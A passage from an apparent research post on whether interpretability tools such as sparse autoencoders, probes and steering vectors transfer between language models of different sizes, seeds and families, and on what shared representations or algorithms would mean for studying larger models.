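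A model's coordinates also change during training. An SAE from the end of one Pythia-70M run explained 91% of the variance in its own layer, but it reconstructed activations from an early checkpoint of the same run less accurately than guessing their average would. Applying a rotation raised the explained variance on the early checkpoint to 73%. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and the post calls it the most dubious part of the work.

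### Other sizes in the same family

To move tools between models of different sizes, Chen and colleagues used the affine maps from their stitching experiments.

SAEs moved from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B left 21 to 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained. This was better than random but clearly worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. Some loss is unavoidable, because a moved dictionary can only read and write as many dimensions as the small model has. A dictionary moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, for example, can use only 512 of the larger model's 768 dimensions.

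The moved SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. An SAE that started from the moved dictionary needed 30 to 50% fewer training operations to explain around 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes the compute for fitting the map, but not for training the small model's SAE or collecting activations, so the reduction matters mainly to someone who wants SAEs for both models anyway. For small dictionaries, fitting the map can take as many operations as it saves.

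On average across eight classification data sets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M's activations was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M directly. The information the Pythia-70M probe used was therefore still linearly readable in the larger model.

Steering vectors transferred with mixed results. Chen and colleagues took the average difference between Gemma's activations on English text and on its translation into another European language. They moved this vector between the 2B and 9B models and counted how often the receiving model answered English prompts in the other language. The moved vectors worked on average, but for individual languages they tended either to do about as well as the receiving model's own vectors or to have almost no effect. Vectors for common languages tended to work better than those for rare ones. Vectors for instructions about the format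 of an answer were less successful.

The SAE features showed a similar split. Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences so that their structure stayed the same while their content changed ("I bought apples, bananas, and pears" became "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish"). They called a feature structural if it responded to every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and semantic if it responded only to some, as a feature for food would. They then transferred an SAE from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and compared each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction in the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. A feature for family relations would probably count as semantic, so we can't predict from its type alone whether it would transfer well.

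### Why a small model can only supply part of a map

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a reason why such maps should exist. Their hypothesis is that an affine map connects any two models that share a tokenizer and training data, at suitable layers. They assume a large universal space of features, of which each model keeps a lower-dimensional projection. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector for some text in the universal space, and we leave out the offsets, the small and the large model have

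$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{small}}=P_{\text{small}}^\top\mathbf{z},\qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{large}}=P_{\text{large}}^\top\mathbf{z}$$

The map between them first recovers $\mathbf{z}$ from the small model's vector and then projects it into the large model. But the small model has fewer dimensions than the universal space, so its vector can't determine all of $\mathbf{z}$. The map is exact for every $\mathbf{z}$ only if the small model keeps everything that the large one keeps. On this account, some features should transfer well and others should be missing from the small model. Chen and colleagues found a similar mixture for semantic features.

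The direct evidence for a universal space is weak. Bello and colleagues found that a linear map between the SAE dictionaries of Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B had less error than one between random matrices. But they paired features by their position in each dictionary, and there is no obvious reason why separately trained SAEs would have their features in the same order.

The reported steering results are better support. Vectors from a small model kept their effect in a larger model of the same family. In one example, a vector from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B continue a passage about confusion and religion with a story about dogs.

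### One direction up to 235 billion parameters

The transfer across the widest range of sizes was within the Qwen3 family. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction that makes a reasoning model check its own work less often, and moved it from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to models with up to 235 billion.

The direction came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points from one solution, each just before the small model wrote something like "Wait" and started a check. The description at each point included a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko edited this prediction to say that the solution would continue without a check, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the differences between the two across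 the 35 points.

For each larger model, Vitenko fitted an affine map on ordinary text, multiplied the direction by its matrix, and added the result at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning. The test used 400 mathematics questions:

| Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, where the direction came from | 30.2% | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 |
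| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 |

Random directions moved through the same maps made the answers 3.5 to 7.2% longer, so the shortening doesn't come from the maps or the disturbance alone. This is good evidence that the direction has a similar effect across models that differ in size by more than a factor of 100.

The similar percentages are weaker evidence because Vitenko tuned the strength for each model to produce them. Using separate questions, Vitenko considered the strengths that kept accuracy close to normal and chose the one whose saving came closest to the small model's. The savings would look alike even if the direction were much less efficient in some models. We also don't know how much of the effect the transfer preserved, because Vitenko did not train a natural language autoencoder on any of the larger models. A different kind of direction, built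 from the larger models' own activations, saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model.

The accuracy figures also make steering look more effective than it is, because the larger models answered at least 97.8% of these questions correctly without it. On competition problems, the direction lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.0 points at every model size.

Applying the small model's autoencoder to the larger models worked much less well. Vitenko mapped the larger models' activations into the small model's space, encoded and reconstructed them with the autoencoder, and mapped the results back. This kept 0.334 of the variance for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B one, compared with 0.632 for the small model's own activations.

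Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the text step, because the maps alone kept 0.584 and 0.686. However, the text step also loses a lot on the small model's own activations, where it usually keeps 63%. It kept nearly as much of what the maps let through, roughly 57% (0.334/0.584) and 56% (0.386/0.686). This division is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the maps account for most of the difference between reading a larger model and reading the small one.

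The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. Vitenko compared the descriptions at points where the small and the larger model had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start a check. Differences between the descriptions had rank correlations of only 0.07 to 0.19 with differences in behaviour.

These results are consistent with the successful steering. Steering only requires the map to get one direction roughly right, whereas rebuilding an activation requires it to get all the important directions right. A higher steering strength can also make up for some of the map's error.

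### Other families

Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers and training data, so the conditions in Bello and colleagues' hypothesis no longer hold. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this case by moving probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and for sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in both directions for each pair.

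Within each model, they first showed that the best probe is usually not the best steering vector. Let $\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the difference between the average activations of, say, true and false answers, and let $\Sigma$ describe how much activations vary among answers of the same kind. They computed a range of directions

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

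When $\lambda$ is very large, this is the mean difference. When it is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. That helps a probe, because such variation hides the difference it has to detect. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference, when both were scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated text equally.

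To move these directions, Sadeghi and Becker fitted affine maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with the two concepts. They scored a moved probe by the share of the target model's own probing performance that it kept, not counting what chance would give. They scored a moved steering vector by its effect relative to the target's own mean difference. The table gives the results for truthfulness, with the correct rule and with the two rules swapped:

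| From and to | Probe, correct rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

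Transfer works badly when the rules are swapped, as in the two-dimensional example. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule were nearly useless, and steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule had no useful effect. A researcher who used the wrong rule could easily conclude that Gemma represents truthfulness differently from the other two models.

With the correct rules, probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance across both concepts, and steering vectors kept 44 to 93%. Probes did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

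The comparison exaggerates the gap, however, because the probe score has a ceiling. The score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the moved probe separates true and false answers only 70% as far. If the scores follow bell curves, the moved probe still has an AUROC of about 0.91 and keeps about 86% of the performance above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation directly, the moved probes kept 65 to 79% of it and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. All 12 come from the same three models, so they aren't independent. By the criteria the researchers had set in advance, nine pairs were inconclusive.

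Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps. They predicted 48 to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on unseen Wikipedia text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Probes still worked with these poor maps. A probe needs only one direction, so it can work even if the map gets most of the activation wrong. A successful probe is therefore strong evidence about one concept but weak evidence about the rest of the representation.

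A moved steering vector can also work when it points in a different direction from the target model's own. In the two sentiment experiments that moved vectors into Gemma, the moved vectors had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had about 70% of its effect. This is probably because Gemma's mean difference consists mostly of variation unrelated to sentiment. Cosine similarity can therefore understate how similarly two vectors steer a model, as well as overstate it.

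These results are better than the mixed results of language steering within the Gemma family would suggest. They don't show that the distance between models is unimportant, because the studies moved different concepts, used different maps and measured success in different ways. To measure the effect of distance, researchers would have to move the same probes and vectors between seeds, sizes and families of models, with maps fitted on the same text.

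### Other architectures and unpaired data

None of these experiments moved a probe, a steering vector or an SAE between a transformer and a model of a different design, such as Mamba. The affine maps would work the same way, but a steering vector could arrive at the wrong token because of Mamba's one-position delay.

All the maps so far also require researchers to run both models on the same texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement for text-embedding models in *Harnessing the universal geometry of embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into another's using two unmatched collections of vectors, one from each model. They report that the translated vectors closely resemble the target model's own, even when the models have different architectures.

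This would be impossible if the two clouds of vectors had unrelated shapes, so it is evidence for shared geometry. But the translators are neural networks, which can bend the space in ways an affine map can't. Since each vector represents a whole text, a good translation also doesn't show how either model gets from "France" to "Paris".

### Named relations

None of these studies transferred an encoding of a named relation, such as "capital of" or "parent of", between models. Truthfulness, sentiment and the language of an answer are properties of a single text, and we can change them by adding the same vector every time. To answer questions about capitals, however, a model has to get from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo, so the target depends on the country.

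Moving a linear relational embedding (LRE) would work much like moving an SAE, with a reverse map on its input (the subject's vector) and a forward map on its output (the object's vector). Since the two vectors come from different layers, researchers would have to fit the maps separately.

The results for other tools suggest that mapping inputs between models would be harder for an LRE than it was for a truthfulness probe. A truthfulness probe has to separate only two groups, so it can still work when the map loses most of the variance. An LRE for capitals has to distinguish dozens of countries, and if the map loses the difference between Austria and Hungary, the LRE will confuse Vienna with Budapest.

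We could test the input and output sides separately. To test the input side, we would map the target model's vectors for countries back into the source model, apply the original LRE there, and check which capitals it predicts. To test the output side, we would apply the LRE to the source model's vectors, map the results into the target model's last layer, and check which cities the target's output head produces. If only the first test succeeded, the two models would share what they store about a country, but the map would not carry the answer over in a form the target model can use.

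## What shared structure would mean for interpretability

Interpretability researchers do much of their detailed work on small open models, which take little compute to run and whose activations anyone can read. The models people most want to understand are usually larger, and outsiders often can't inspect their activations. Researchers therefore need to know when a finding about a model such as Gemma-2 2B also holds for a larger or closed one.

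If a small language model and a larger one share only neighbour structure, the small model can give a researcher hypotheses to test on the larger one. For example, if the small model places Joseph Kennedy near John Kennedy and far from Indira Gandhi, the larger one may also group people by family. But a list of neighbours doesn't give the researcher a direction to read or edit.

If the directions also match after an affine map, researchers can reuse tools built for the smaller model. A probe for generation should still work once the map is applied, and a dictionary can keep its labels. But fitting the map requires the larger model's activations, so only the developer can do this for a closed model.

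If both models also compute "ancestor of" from a pair of vectors in the same way, an edit should have the same effect in both. Suppose both use a cone. If we move Eric's vector until both its coordinates are larger than Nicholas's, both models should treat Eric as a descendant of Nicholas.

Researchers can reuse an account of one model's steps for another model, and predict that model's mistakes, only if the two share an algorithm. For example, a model that follows parent-child links one at a time should do worse on longer chains, while chain length should have much less effect on a model that compares coordinates.

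### Neurons

Findings about one model would be easiest to reuse in another if single neurons did the same job in every model. Researchers could then keep a label such as "responds to commas" without fitting a map between the models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the most favourable case, GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed.

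"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" matched each neuron in one model to the neuron in each of four others whose activity correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. Some of the many candidates will correlate fairly well by chance, so the paper subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's neurons. It called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (a little over 1%) and about 4% of those in GPT-2 small met this threshold.

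The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary. The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text, which are all properties of the text rather than relations between entities.

When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, the correlation with the best match in the other model averaged 0.29 for neurons and 0.68 for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The models can share more than the neuron figure suggests, because a concept can lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Labels for neurons mostly can't be reused, even between models that differ only in random seed, but labels for SAE features may be reusable.

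### Dictionary features

More than a quarter of Pythia's SAE features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of architecture by comparing each feature's best correlation in Mamba with its best correlation in a second Pythia model, trained from another seed. The two differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of the features, so for most features, changing the architecture weakened the match barely more than changing the seed did. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth.

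This supports reusing labels, but the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Features with a more complex theme, probably including one for family descent, typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features with a moderate correlation can still represent the same concept, since they may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most strongly.

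Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared how dictionaries are arranged in models of different sizes. They paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it best, then compared the decoder directions of the paired features using two scores. SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that first drops the weakest directions, can be high even for spaces that match only after a linear map. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between features in one model with those in the other. For middle layers of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, while random pairings scored close to zero on both. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, studied the same two models and found peaks of 0.73 for SVCCA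 and 0.22 for RSA, also in the middle layers.

The gap between the two scores fits the finding that models agree less on exact distances than on other aspects of their geometry. The gap may also exaggerate the disagreement. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles. If they have equal length, the distances between them are almost equal, so the ranking of those distances is mostly noise.

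The high SVCCA score covers only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped features for punctuation and padding, kept only pairs that shared at least one of their top five tokens, and removed cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, chosen partly because their features respond to the same words. These features have a similar arrangement in both models. Lan and colleagues call them "weakly universal", which seems fair.

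Son and colleagues suggest that practitioners could build tools on the 2B model and deploy them "unchanged" on the 9B one, but this doesn't follow from their scores. The models' residual streams have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions, so a probe trained on the small model can't be applied to the large one without a map between them. Even with a map, the SAEs that Chen and colleagues transferred from the 2B to the 9B model were clearly worse than one trained on the larger model.

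Results for particular topics are less consistent. Lan and colleagues found that features for countries had similar arrangements in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with an SVCCA of 0.72 against 0.14 for shuffled pairs. Between Gemma-1 2B and Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 0.39 and 0.17, and with only 21 features the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Son and colleagues combined the features for countries and people, the score was 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that the models rarely saw the two topics together in training. That is hard to believe, since news reports often mention people and countries together, and a score below the baseline looks more like a problem with the pairing. The unstable results are unfortunate because "born in" connects people to countries.

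### Two dictionaries for one model

Comparisons like these also depend on SAEs learning the same features in every training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAE's random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. About 42% of roughly 33,000 features were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30% of roughly 131,000 were shared on Llama 3 8B.

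Some unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

A feature in one SAE can lack a match in another even when both SAEs capture the same concept. Suppose a model stores generation and sex in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can rebuild every point in the plane by adding positive amounts of at most two of its directions. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature would count as shared.

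In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features differed between runs but together covered a similar subspace each time. Some of that overlap would occur by chance, because the subspace has an effective dimension about 60% of the full space. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise the unstable directions in one SAE did almost as well on another.

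The stable features also carried most of the useful information. Removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Anyone comparing two models would therefore do well to train several SAEs on each and start with the features that recur across a model's SAEs.

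Feature stability across seeds also depends on how many features the SAE allows to be active at once. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

These results limit how much similarity a comparison of two models can find. With Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, Pythia-160M and an exact copy of it would seem to share only 42% of their features. A low percentage of shared features is therefore evidence that two models differ only if it is well below the percentage for two SAEs on the same model. Wang and colleagues are unusual in reporting this baseline.

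Dictionaries can also match because their SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. Features from different layers of one Gemma model may therefore look alike partly for this reason. The shared seed probably matters less when comparing the 2B and 9B models, because their vectors have different widths and the same seed wouldn't give matching directions.

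### The same circle, two ways to add

Even if two models' representations match perfectly, the models may use them differently. The clearest example comes from small networks trained to add numbers as on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues studied this task with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually placed the numbers on a circle:

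$$\mathbf{E}_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=2\pi k/p$$

Here $p$ is the number of positions on the clock and $k$ is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle.

Some networks then add the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Others take the average of the two points and work out which slice of the circle it falls in, which they call the Pizza algorithm. The scores for a possible answer $c$ are

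$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

On an ordinary clock with $k=1$, four sums that all equal 8 give:

| Sum | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their average is the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so Pizza can't give 8 for the first sum and 10 for the second. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three got 100%.

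If a Clock and a Pizza network use the same values of $k$, a rotation can turn one set of circles into the other. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap would both be 1, and a probe for the numbers would transfer perfectly. But a researcher who had studied only the Clock network would be wrong about how the Pizza network adds, and wouldn't expect it to do badly on 1 + 7. Comparing later layers, after the networks have combined the two numbers, could reveal the difference, because Pizza's vectors get shorter as the numbers get further apart.

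Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention varied. Extrapolating from a small model to a larger one is therefore risky, since a change in size could change the algorithm while the representation of the inputs stays the same.

### How general an algorithm is

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and the sets from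 several circles overlap at the right answer. If so, the number of circles needed should grow with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and the researchers confirmed this for Clock networks, Pizza networks and multilayer perceptrons.

Whether two models share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The abstract description holds for all these networks and correctly predicts how many circles they need. It doesn't predict that one circle fails on 1 + 7 in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. A researcher can reuse a description of one model for another only at a level of detail that fits both.

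Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a similar split on a wider set of tasks, such as working out the result of reordering five items twice. They reported that all the networks represented each reordering as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. But several sets of matrices give the right answer, and networks with different random seeds learned different sets. They concluded that networks share principles, but the details of how each implements them are somewhat arbitrary.

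Chughtai and colleagues checked their account of the shared algorithm carefully, including by removing the parts of the network they had identified as important. But McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. If researchers can disagree about a network with one hidden layer, they should be careful about assuming that an explanation of one language model will hold for another.

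*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) also warns that a network can perform well with disordered internals. It proposes that training tends to split what could be one function into redundant pieces and tangle them with unrelated functions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that such defects are largely invisible in a network's ordinary outputs. Two representations can be equivalent on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to interventions.

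One model might store a single copy of the fact that Paul is Eric's father, while another stores separate copies for answering "Who is Eric's father?" and "Who is Paul's son?". Both models answer correctly at first, but if a researcher edits the fact, the second may change only one of its answers. Researchers don't yet know how common this is in language models, but they can check for it by testing each edit on several phrasings.

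### Building on earlier findings

Chughtai and colleagues write that if universality holds, insights from small models will carry over to the ones people use. Researchers could then build something like the "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues imagined and use it to identify the parts of each new model. If universality fails, both Chughtai and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues would put more effort into automated methods that can interpret large models directly. Gurnee and colleagues add that researchers should first study whatever models have in common, because it is probably more fundamental.

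Induction circuits, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, are the best example of findings from one architecture helping researchers study another. Researchers had already described these circuits in transformers when Wang and colleagues looked for them in Mamba. They replaced activations along chosen paths and traced Mamba's version mainly to layer 17 of 24, where a short convolution merges neighbouring tokens. The transformer account gave them a good idea of what to look for, but they still had to find where the circuit was and how it differed. They haven't yet measured how similar the two circuits are.

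On the sceptical view, partial overlap is most misleading where a larger model has learned something new. A dictionary from a small model can't include a feature for something that model never learned. When a researcher applies the dictionary to a larger model, they see a long list of familiar features with sensible labels, while anything new ends up in the unexplained variance, together with ordinary errors from the map and the SAE.

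Some features do seem to be specific to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adapted crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once, to isolate features that only one of the models has. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B. These differences probably come from the developers' choice of data and training rather than from size, so they support the sceptical view only indirectly. Wang and colleagues also warn that crosscoders can wrongly separate two features for the same concept if each responds more strongly to different examples.

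Sceptics seem right that a mechanism's absence from a small model is very little evidence about whether a larger one has it. Qin and colleagues found that only models above roughly ten billion parameters could infer unstated family relations when random strings replaced the names. Someone who had tested only smaller models could easily have concluded that language models can't do this at all. But when a small model does have a mechanism, it makes sense to look for the same one in a larger model.

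### Larger and closed models

There is less evidence for the models where these inferences would be most useful. Gurnee, Wang, Lan, Son and their colleagues all compared models with open weights and at most nine billion parameters. A few experiments on relations and steering used larger open models. Qin and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Vitenko transferred one steering direction to a model with 235 billion.

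Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, but they can test predictions about its answers. If a small model and a closed model both follow links between relatives, the closed model's accuracy should fall as the chain of links gets longer, at least when it has to answer without reasoning step by step. A drop in accuracy would be fairly weak evidence that the closed model follows links, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. If accuracy stayed flat over long chains, the closed model would probably be using a different mechanism.

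Developers could do much more, because they can train several sizes of one model and read the activations of each. They could fit a map from a small model's activations to a large model's, then check whether the parts the map doesn't explain affect the large model's answers. That would directly test whether the large model's new abilities depend on something the smaller one lacks.
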